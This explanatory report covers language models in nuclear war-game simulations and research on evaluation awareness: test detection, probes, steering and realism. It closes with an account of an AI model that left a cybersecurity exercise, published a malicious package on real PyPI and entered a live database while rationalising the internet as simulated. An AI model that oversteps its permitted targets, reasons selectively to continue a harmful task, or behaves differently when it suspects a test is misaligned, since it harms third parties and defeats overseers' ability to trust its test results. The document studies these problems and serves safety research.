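In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put a single language model in charge of eight fictional nations in each simulation. Each nation was named after a colour and had a simplified version of a real country's history and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. They tested five models in a neutral scenario, one that opened with an invasion and one that opened with a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

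No model showed statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days in any scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear action. In the neutral scenario, 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear. Each simulation contained hundreds of actions, so this was an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. Llama-2-Chat averaged 0.4. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm, averaged 20.4 and once gave the justification "We have it! Let's use it."

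The prompt told the models that their actions "will have real-world consequences" and did not mention a simulation. A model that took this literally would have treated the launches as real. But the prompt also mentioned other "AI-controlled nations", called them Purple and Orange, and made nuclear strikes available once a resource reached 10, all of which suggest a simulation.

The models could not win or lose. Rivera and colleagues scored actions for escalation, from −2 for a de-escalating action to 60 for a nuclear one, but did not show the models the scores. The models had only their nations' aims to guide them, and some of these aims encouraged conflict. Orange, for instance, wanted to recover its historic borders "by all available means".

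Each model wrote down its private reasoning before acting. GPT-3.5, playing Red, explained a full nuclear attack on Purple as a way to neutralise Purple's nuclear threat and establish Red's dominance in the region. A model could have written this whether it believed the prompt or was playing along, so the reasoning does not show how GPT-3.5 understood its situation.

### Experts and models in the same war game

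In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same war game to language models and to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president on a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. They set the rules of engagement for a group of American warships with a new AI-controlled weapon system. The weapon then misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, and the teams had to choose a response. The listed options included an invasion but no nuclear strike, so the study is about escalation in general. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 games for every version of the experiment.

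The instructions made it clear that this was a game. Each model was to "help simulate a wargame conducted by a team of humans" and match human behaviour as accurately as possible. The briefing listed the president's priorities in order: protecting American service members, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. The designers made sure that no option was best.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of the AI weapon to select targets. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, the share of games in which GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels rose by about 17 percentage points. The priorities included avoiding escalation, but protecting American lives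 ranked higher, which may explain the increase.

When the researchers stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were merely role-playing as military decision-makers, the results stayed the same within statistical uncertainty. Such a reminder may have no effect on how a model plays, but this experiment can't establish that, because the original instructions already described a war game and nothing told the models that the crisis was real. The models also failed to respond to much bigger changes. Teams described as "strict pacifists" did not make significantly different choices from teams of "aggressive sociopaths", so the models could easily have ignored a reminder about role-play too.

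### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne ranked them on a numerical scale but showed the models only the descriptions.

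Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The 95% includes every game in which a side reached level 450, a limited nuclear strike, or higher. But two of the higher levels are threats. At 850 a leader targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it gives a final warning. Claude once explained its choice of 850 as "staying below actual nuclear use".

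The simulation also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The 95% figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon. Models reached all-out strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents raised GPT-5.2's moves to that level twice, from 725 and 950 on the scale.

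Winning depended on territory, which stood for strategic advantage. A side won as soon as it led by 5 points; otherwise, the side ahead at the end won. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, with some exceptions for empty threats. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won, as in the game the WOPR plays in *WarGames*.

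None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing badly. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving in. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, a concession loses ground unless the opponent concedes at least as much in the same turn, so a model playing to win has little reason to concede.

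GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most with the scenario. In open-ended games it reached 450 only 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a fixed deadline it reached 450 every time and won 75%. The deadline may not fully explain the difference because, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one of these, the leader was told that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

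The scenarios addressed the model as the leader of a country and described the crisis as if it were happening. They also had features of a game, such as a "critical rule" that whoever held more territory at turn 15 would win everything. The models referred to these features in their reasoning. Before one nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)", and in another game Claude cited what "the scenario explicitly states" about its opportunity. These remarks are decent evidence that the models registered the rules, but they don't show that the models would have acted differently in a crisis they believed was real. Payne compared opponents, scenarios and deadlines, but did not compare a game with a real crisis.

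### Whether play predicts real decisions

Rivera and colleagues see the escalation as a reason for great caution about using language models in the military. Bloomberg had already reported in July 2023 that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models for military planning in a simulated conflict. The best evidence for their view is that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons after being told that the consequences would be real. They add that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious. They suspect that the models absorbed a bias from the literature on international relations, which covers escalation more than de-escalation, but they have not tested this.

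A stronger argument for the warning holds whether or not the models believed the crisis was real. A military system advising on a real crisis would probably receive a briefing, a set of national aims and a list of options, much as the models did in these games. If the text were the same, the model would have no basis for giving different advice. A model that recommended a strike in a game because it was "only playing" could then recommend one to people who would act on it.

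People who think the moves reveal little about real decisions can point to how much the models' behaviour changes with the setting. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), Payne had models choose between safe, moderate and risky options in several stories. In three military and diplomatic scenarios, the models chose the riskiest option in one of more than 700 decisions. In a civilian scenario called "Championship Strategy", they chose the equivalent option 85.6% of the time when the decision was about avoiding losses. Payne concluded that the earlier warnings about escalation were "overly simplistic".

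About six months later, his own tournament produced nuclear escalation in nearly every game. The two results are hard to compare because the models and tasks had changed. But the tournament's rules rewarded the side that escalated further, which supports the idea that models do what the game rewards. This is not very reassuring, because a real crisis can also have deadlines and a superior who defines success as holding territory.

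*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models treat games differently. Several models refused to answer when they were asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic board game. However, the board game also added a story, a range of alternatives, and rules that made launching the best move. The study was designed to compare languages, so it did not measure the effect of calling the decision a game.

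The human experts in Lamparth's study were also playing a game, and they often chose force. The estimated probability of aggression on the second move was 94% among teams that had acted aggressively on the first, and 65% among teams that had tried to de-escalate. The study counted some fairly mild actions as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), people and models played through the same geopolitical simulations, and both generally chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. People therefore escalate in exercises too, and few would infer from an expert's moves in a war game that she wants a war.

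But models and experts can make similar choices through very different processes. Lamparth and colleagues found that the players their models simulated rarely disagreed, made short statements and mostly failed to engage with one another. Asking a model to write such a discussion before choosing made its choices more aggressive. If a change of format can change a model's choices, agreement with experts in one war game is a weak reason to expect agreement in a real crisis.

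This comparison doesn't give either argument much support, because the people and the models were all playing a game. The comparison can show whether a model plays like an expert, but not whether the model or the expert would make the same decision if lives depended on it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) draws on earlier wargaming research to argue that a simulation's level of abstraction can influence how much moral judgement it involves. If this is true of models as well as people, a game that reduces a war to a territory score could exaggerate the models' willingness to launch nuclear weapons. This is plausible but hasn't been tested in Payne's game.

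On balance, the three studies are weak evidence about what a model would do if it believed its order would launch real missiles. They are better evidence that a model will often pursue the objective a scenario gives it, including with nuclear weapons, unless its training or the scenario gives it a strong enough reason to stop.

### The same crisis as a game and as real

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published a controlled comparison in which the same models face the same nuclear crisis twice, described once as a game and once as real, with nothing else changed. Rivera and colleagues used only the "real" wording, and Lamparth and colleagues used only a game. Comparing results across studies is no substitute. Rivera's and Payne's studies, for example, used different models and rules, and they reported different measures. Nuclear actions made up less than 0.3% of the safety-trained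 models' actions in Rivera's study, while Payne reported the share of games that reached his nuclear threshold, which was 95%.

The nearest experiment is *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026). Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt varied five features of the war, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, in all 32 combinations. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". Each model answered each prompt ten times, which produced 12,800 answers in total.

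The extra sentence lowered the average willingness from 20.72 to 7.29. Willingness fell in all 20 models, and the largest drop was in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from 26.83 to 0.06. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 models without the sentence, but civilian victims were the most important for 12 models when it was included. This shift happened mainly because the chance of success lost influence, and the evidence that models in general gave more weight to civilians was weak.

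This shows that one sentence about the situation can change a model's decision about war, which makes it hard to infer real intentions from either set of answers. But the experiment compares a prompt that mentions a test with one that does not, and neither specifies whether the war is real. The added sentence also mentions human values, which may hint at the desired answer. Chupilkin notes that the design cannot separate the effects of the words "tested", "alignment" and "human values".

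*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) likewise adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios, and puts models in the role of real states. It cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. Testing whether models act differently when a crisis is described as a game or as real would therefore require many runs. For example, if a model used nuclear weapons in 19 of 20 runs described as a game and 15 of 20 described as real, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time even if the description had no effect.

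The model also has to believe the description, and writing "this is real" at the top of a prompt does not ensure that it will. Researchers could ask the model how likely it is that the crisis is real, using separate runs so that the question does not affect its decision. If the model gives a higher probability in the "real" version and launches less often there, it can tell the versions apart and acts on the difference, so results from games would overstate the danger. If it gives a low probability in both versions and still launches, it has not believed the description, and researchers would learn little about how it would act in a real crisis.

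If the launches continued even though p was high, researchers could next change the objective. In Payne's game, for example, they could subtract points for civilian deaths in the "real" version and keep the other rules the same. If the model then stopped launching, it had probably been following a score that did not depend on whether the crisis was real.

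## Language models that suspect they are being tested

Asking a model how likely it is that a crisis is real helps only if the model can tell and its answer is related to how it then acts. Researchers have studied both points mostly with safety tests rather than war games. They call a model's ability or tendency to judge that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. Current models recognise most tests when asked to look for them, but they also mistake some real work for a test. What they write about a situation is a fairly poor guide to how they act in it.

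### How well models recognise a test

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models distinguish tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to classify them. They reported the results as an AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

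The forum review *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on *agentic* transcripts, in which a model uses tools over many steps, because directory structures and system settings revealed which ones were tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, reports a best score of 0.95 on agentic transcripts.

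Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest. The two studies used different transcripts, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't measure progress. The wording of the question also affects the scores. Needham and colleagues used five questions that worked well for one model, but Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate another model's score by up to 0.08.

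A high score may also partly reflect which model wrote the transcripts rather than the judge's ability to recognise tests. Every judge model Li and colleagues used rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Among real transcripts, the model that wrote them explained about 11% of the variation in the judges' ratings, when it should have explained none.

These studies ask the model directly, so their results are probably close to an upper limit on what it notices unprompted. Models volunteer such suspicions much less often. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy institute IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of tests, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed any such awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

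A third method examines a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates a property from these numbers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six models whose weights are public. At the best layer for each model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of suspicion, and the models were hardly more likely to mention testing when the probe rated a prompt as highly test-like. A model's failure to mention testing is therefore only weak evidence that it has not detected a test.

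### Mistakes in both directions

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used actual ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI to measure how often a model mistakes real use for a test, which an AUROC does not show. GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests as tests, largely because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It also labelled 5.38% of the real conversations as tests. The mistake was understandable, since many of these conversations came from users who were trying out the model informally or wanted help with schoolwork, and homework questions look like exam questions.

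Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI reported that one of its models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The paper, written for AISI, followed an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer whom it called simulated. When the researchers later asked the model whether the developer was real, about 12% of its answers cited the date, 2026, as a sign that somebody had staged the environment. The date was correct, but the model's training text presumably ended earlier, so the present looked like an invented future. An exercise run on the same day would normally show the same date, so the date is not evidence either way.

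Some models made the opposite mistake in AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises. In their *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, seven of the eight models stated more often that the outside services were real than that they were simulated. In one run, Mythos 5 concluded from a security certificate that it had reached the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but another language model was making up the replies. The eighth model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, correctly stated in 89% of runs that the replies to its commands were fabricated.

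### Why a correlation is not enough

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to link what models believe about a scenario to how they act in it. Lynch and colleagues placed models in staged company scenarios where they could do harm, for example by blackmail. The models committed harmful acts more often in runs where they had written that the scenario was real than in runs where they had written that it was a test.

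The model's suspicion that it is being tested may not be the cause of its better behavior. The researchers did not assign the beliefs. The model produced both the belief and the act, so something else could have influenced both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model works carefully in 100 runs and carelessly in another 100. It calls the scenario a test in 80 of the careful runs and 20 of the careless ones, and calls it real in the rest. It does harm in 10% of the careful runs and 60% of the careless ones, regardless of which label it chose. Harm then occurs in 20 of the 100 runs labelled "test" and 50 of the 100 labelled "real", even though the model's belief about the scenario had no effect on its behaviour.

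The influence could also run the other way, with a model that is already going to refuse explaining its refusal by saying that the scenario looks like a test. The labels also record what the model wrote, and Heidari and colleagues found that this had little connection with what their probes could read. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and keep everything else the same.

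### Changing the belief by wording

The easiest approach to try is telling the model what kind of situation it is in. In Chupilkin's experiment, one sentence about testing greatly reduced models' stated willingness to start a war. But the exact wording matters a great deal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a marker when it detected a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was deployed for real use had a much weaker effect. The two statements are not equivalent, because a company can test a model that is already in use.

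A model can also read such a statement without believing it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to fix this by training a small model on documents about thousands of invented facts, with each document stating its fact in a labelled slot at the top. After training on ten thousand facts, the model treated a new fact in that slot as its own knowledge in 86% of simple questions, compared with 9% before. Preliminary attempts to use the method in safety audits of the small model had negative results. Sutradhar and Roger say that small models often act as if they believe an ordinary test prompt anyway, which would leave little for the method to change.

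Contrary to expectation, models sometimes behave better when a prompt seems real. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes work by Xiong and colleagues, who rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary requests. Deception fell by about 25% on average and honesty rose by about 13%. Rewriting also changes other features of a prompt, though, and a shorter, plainer question may be easier to answer honestly.

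Järviniemi and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to give a model evidence that its situation was real. They took the record of Mythos 5's run from just before its attack and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the model's notes. These indicated or stated that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The researchers then either let the model continue, with a simulator generating all the replies so that nobody could be harmed, or asked it about the situation in a separate run.

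After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would hurt a real person and was not allowed, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between what they said about harm and what they did. For three of those six, the gap largely disappeared when they were asked only whether the developer was real.

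The evidence therefore changed Mythos 5's answers far more than its conduct. The strike-or-hold program with the same score in both worlds behaves similarly, because it can correctly estimate that the world is real and still strike. The comparison is not exact, because a model asked a direct question may weigh the evidence in a way it never does during a task, so its answer may not reflect the belief it was acting on.

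### Editing the reasoning and the activations

Researchers can also edit a model's reasoning after it has read the prompt. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment of this kind. Covert behaviour, meaning acts that the model conceals, became more common when researchers deleted the model's remarks that it was in a test, and less common when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that lacked them. This is better evidence of a cause than sorting runs by whether the model made the remarks itself, because the researchers decided which runs contained them. The effect was clear but partial, and the speaker could not fully explain why. Deleting a remark may leave the suspicion in place elsewhere in the network.

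Changing the activations should alter the suspicion more directly. Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "test" side of their probe while the model was writing, a technique called *steering*. Stated suspicion rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This shows that the direction they found influences what models write about being tested, but they did not measure whether the models then behaved better.

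Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) also measured behavior in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They looked for the neurons (individual numbers in a model's activations) that differed most between sentences in which the model remarked on a test and other sentences in the same reasoning. They then fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average value for the other sentences. This reduced the share of runs with a remark about testing from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and the set of prompts, to 1.4% or less. Fixing 5,000 randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

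Refusals of harmful requests also fell, but Feng and colleagues show that reduced suspicion does not explain most of the drop. In QwQ-32B, the model they studied most closely, refusals fell even in runs where the model had never mentioned a test, and the loss of remarks about testing accounted for only 4% to 10% of the decrease. The same neurons also contributed directly to refusals. When the researchers kept that contribution and changed everything else, about half of the lost refusals returned, but the remarks about testing did not.

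A steering experiment can change a model's behavior without acting through the model's belief that it is being tested, because the direction that a researcher labels "suspects a test" may also represent other things. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering a small OpenAI model towards sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming. A model's odd behavior in a test might therefore come from sycophancy towards the researchers rather than a plan to mislead them.

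Models' suspicion that they are being tested makes progress harder to judge. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 carried an attack on an outsider through to the last stage in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the later Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, and the newer models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. OpenAI also names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its results for GPT-6 Astra.

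### The base-rate problem

A model can have good reason to suspect a test even when it has noticed nothing odd. Developers train and test models in many artificial environments, and if nearly every task a model has met was artificial, the next one probably will be too. The probability that a task is artificial, before the model considers any details of that task, is the *base rate*. Bayes' rule combines it with whatever the model observes.

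Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 situations are artificial and 100 are real, a split invented for this example. Suppose also that 99% of the artificial situations and 5% of the real ones look like tests. These rates are close to those that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2.

| | Looks like a test | Looks real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Real | 5 | 95 | 100 |

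Now the model meets a situation that looks real. Real situations are 95 times as likely to look real as artificial ones, so this appearance is strong evidence. But only 95 of the 194 situations that look real are real, so the probability that this one is real is about 49%, and a model that concludes "this is probably a simulation" has done the arithmetic correctly.

Acting as if the conclusion were certain would still be wrong. In strike-or-hold, the program should hold whenever the probability that the world is real is above about 1%, and here it is 49%. A situation that looks like a test has only a 5/9,806 probability of being real, or about 0.05%, so the program should strike if hitting something real loses 100 points. It will then strike in the five real situations that look like tests, which is five times in 10,000. If hitting something real lost 10,000 points instead, the program should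 hold there too.

The calculation also depends on using the right base rate. Most of a model's work after release is real, so the mix of situations in training is the wrong starting point. But the model may have no reliable sign that it has been released. A release date in its instructions would not prove it, since a tester could write the same date.

Some evidence suggests that artificial training increases suspicion. Feng and colleagues compared successive versions of Olmo 3, a publicly available model, and found substantially more remarks about testing after its final stage of reinforcement learning. Anthropic saw the rate of such remarks rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a set of tests that closely resembled some of its training material. Both results fit the base-rate argument, but they could equally mean that the models simply became better at recognising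 a familiar kind of test.

Most models do not seem to have followed the argument to its conclusion, or at least they rarely write that they have. A model that expected 99 of every 100 situations to be artificial should have doubted its surroundings in far more than 0.76% of its real work at OpenAI.

### Making tests more realistic

One remedy is to remove the signs that reveal a test, so that the model has less reason to behave differently. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes work on audits, in which one language model invents a scenario and plays everything in it except the model being tested. At each turn, a copy of the tested model criticised anything that looked artificial in the planned next step and picked the most convincing version. The researchers then showed the tested model one audit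 and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 26% of the time, up from 10%, and Claude Opus 4.8 chose it 7% of the time, up from 2%. A model that could not tell the two apart would choose the audit 50% of the time. The more realistic audits also tended to drift away from what they were meant to test.

Williams and colleagues make tests more realistic by taking the opening of an actual conversation, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 judged these to be tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. Tool use is harder to reproduce because the state of a company's computers keeps changing. But when a simulator had the original records and a copy of the code, another model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time.

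Replayed conversations show how a model behaves in ordinary use but are much less informative about rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers can also spoil realistic tests by training on them, since the model may then learn to recognise that kind of test. They could avoid this by keeping the tests out of training.

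A more serious objection is that realistic tests also make real work harder to recognize. If a test looks exactly like real work, a model can't tell them apart by appearance. In the example above, suppose that better design made 10% of the artificial situations look real instead of 1%. Then 990 artificial situations would look real, alongside the 95 real ones, and the probability that a real-looking situation is real would fall from 49% to about 9%. Testers would see more accurately how the model behaves, but a model that takes more risks when it expects a simulation would have more reason to take them in the real world.

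### Acting as if it were real

The other remedy is for the model to behave as if the situation were real, keeping to the same limits whatever it believes. In strike-or-hold, it would hold at every probability and give up one point in each game. Testers would benefit too, because the model's behaviour in a test it had recognised would still predict its behaviour elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

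A system should assume that its own actions have real effects, but remain free to doubt the reports it receives. An officer at NORAD in 1979 who treated every missile on the screen as real would have had reason to recommend retaliation.

The rule must also allow legitimate exercises. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player must find a hidden piece of information on a target machine as a test of security skills. A model that refused to attack anything would be useless there. The designers can define the exercise's *scope*, the set of systems the player is permitted to act on. The model may then attack the machines in scope and must leave all others alone, whether or not it thinks they are simulated. This keeps the model much more useful than a ban on all attacks would, but it depends on the designers defining the scope correctly.

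The rule is hard to rely on because nobody can easily check whether a model has learned it. A model that always keeps to the limits and one that does so only when it suspects a test of conduct will get the same score on any test they recognise, just as reaching the coin and moving right earned the same score in CoinRun's training levels. The most important case is a model that is convinced it is in a simulation while it is connected to real systems, which testers cannot responsibly stage with real victims. They can build a sealed imitation, but a model that holds back there may have learned the rule or may have worked out that the imitation was a test of its conduct.

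## Claude Mythos 5 on the real internet, which it called a simulation

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional company and told the model that its environment was a simulation with no internet access. The environment was actually connected to the open internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on the internet, and 15 real systems ran it.

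In a separate incident, the same model attacked a software developer during the AISI test that Järviniemi and colleagues studied. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose.

### From the exercise to PyPI

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) traces the run's 1,881 actions. The model reached the real internet at about action 30, using credentials it had found inside the exercise. By action 69 it had decided to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software, and wait for the fictional company's systems to install it. This would have harmed nobody on a simulated PyPI, and Anthropic thinks it plausible, but is unsure, that the exercise's designers intended it as the solution.

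The model spent most of the session trying to get an account that could publish. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package went online at about action 1,400, and PyPI removed it in less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One of them leaked its access credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

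The barrier that should have kept the model's actions inside the simulation had failed. The prompt did not provide a second one, because it gave the model no list of permitted targets to check a host against. The model never tried to hide what it was doing, and Anthropic found no sign that it pursued anything except the exercise.

### Certificates and the year 2026

The model considered that the internet might be real. At action 81, it ran into PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In the next action, it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". It then decided, with fair confidence, that the internet was simulated, and continued.

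In July, Anthropic reported two of Claude Mythos 5's reasons for calling the internet a simulation. The model did not recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for websites' identities) behind its connections. The systems it reached also showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged them. Both the authorities and the date were real.

As in the AISI incident, the date was not evidence either way. The unfamiliar certificates were slightly better evidence of a simulation, since the builder of a fake internet would need to issue fake certificates. But a model that learned about certificate authorities from older text may fail to recognise a genuine authority.

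The model's best reason for thinking it was in a simulation was that the prompt said it had no internet access. If that was true, anything that looked like the internet had to be a copy. This was a fair argument at action 30. Anthropic pointed out in July that cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that a player has left the exercise.

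The assumption that it was in a simulation became less reasonable as the run went on. After finding several real internet domains, the model described its surroundings as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When the security firms' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. An exercise about one fictional company would hardly need working copies of email providers, payment processors and malware scanners, so each new one should have made the simulation less plausible. The model instead took each as a sign of how thorough the designers had been, and by that reasoning almost nothing it found could have counted as evidence against a simulation.

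### Two explanations

In July, Anthropic considered the incident closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. The prompt had led the model to a false belief, which it held "arguably reasonably". Anthropic added that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

By 31 August the company had partly changed its position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment failures, "motivated reasoning" and recklessness, but left open how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet and whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. It also said the set-up had contributed, because a model told it has no internet access has some reason to doubt that what it sees is real.

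In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what Claude believed. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed, and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. The earlier wording had already spread. In August, for instance, The Record had reported that the agent "mistakenly believed" it was operating within its guardrails.

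| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Main fault | An environment left open to the internet | The open environment, and misaligned behaviour that it exposed |
| The model's view of its situation | A false belief, arguably a reasonable one | A stated belief that rested on biased reasoning and may not have been entirely genuine |
| Evidence | Mostly what the model did and wrote during the run | Also re-runs with edited evidence, follow-up questions and the model's activations |

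Anthropic uses *biased reasoning* to mean interpreting evidence selectively in ways that help to justify one's actions. *Recklessness* is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. A model can have either fault without the other. A biased model is fairly safe if it stops whenever there is a serious chance of harm, and a model can judge the evidence correctly but still be reckless because it carries on despite the danger.

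Anthropic already knew the main facts of the run in July, including that the model had recognised the real internet and then convinced itself otherwise. If the model was simply misinformed, a sealed environment and an accurate prompt would solve the problem, but if it interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, it could do so again wherever the evidence is mixed. Anthropic still thinks that the incident would not have happened in a sealed environment, which is consistent with either explanation.

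### The same evidence out of context

To find out whether Mythos 5 was able to recognise the signs, Anthropic took the output of each of its commands and showed it to a fresh instance of the model, without the rest of the transcript. It asked whether the output was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. The fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model had clearly called the evidence real in only three cases, or about 1%. It had described the output as part of the simulation 72% of the time and had ignored the question the other 27%. (Three cases out of 1,881 actions would be 0.16%, so these percentages presumably cover only part of the run.)

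Some of this gap has causes other than bias. Anthropic asked the fresh instances directly, whereas the original model was busy with a task and only volunteered its view. This can't explain much, because the original model gave a view on nearly three quarters of the outputs, and it was almost always "simulated". A more important difference is that the fresh instances had not read the prompt, which gave the original model good reason to think it had no internet access. A model with that information should be slower to call anything real.

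However, the prompt can justify only limited doubt that the internet was real. Suppose the model started out 99.9% sure that it was simulated, and each clue was only twice as likely on the real internet as in a copy. Ten independent clues would then raise the probability that the internet was real to about 51%. The clues in this run were not independent, since a designer who copies one website thoroughly may well copy the next, so the probability should still have risen, but more slowly.

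The model's answers moved the other way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, about 60% until action 170, and about 15% by action 250. The rate fell almost to zero after a *compaction*, in which software replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary, and was still near zero when the package went online. After another compaction, it rose to about 40%. A summary contains no new evidence about the internet, so the model's answers seem to have depended partly on how the record of the run was worded.

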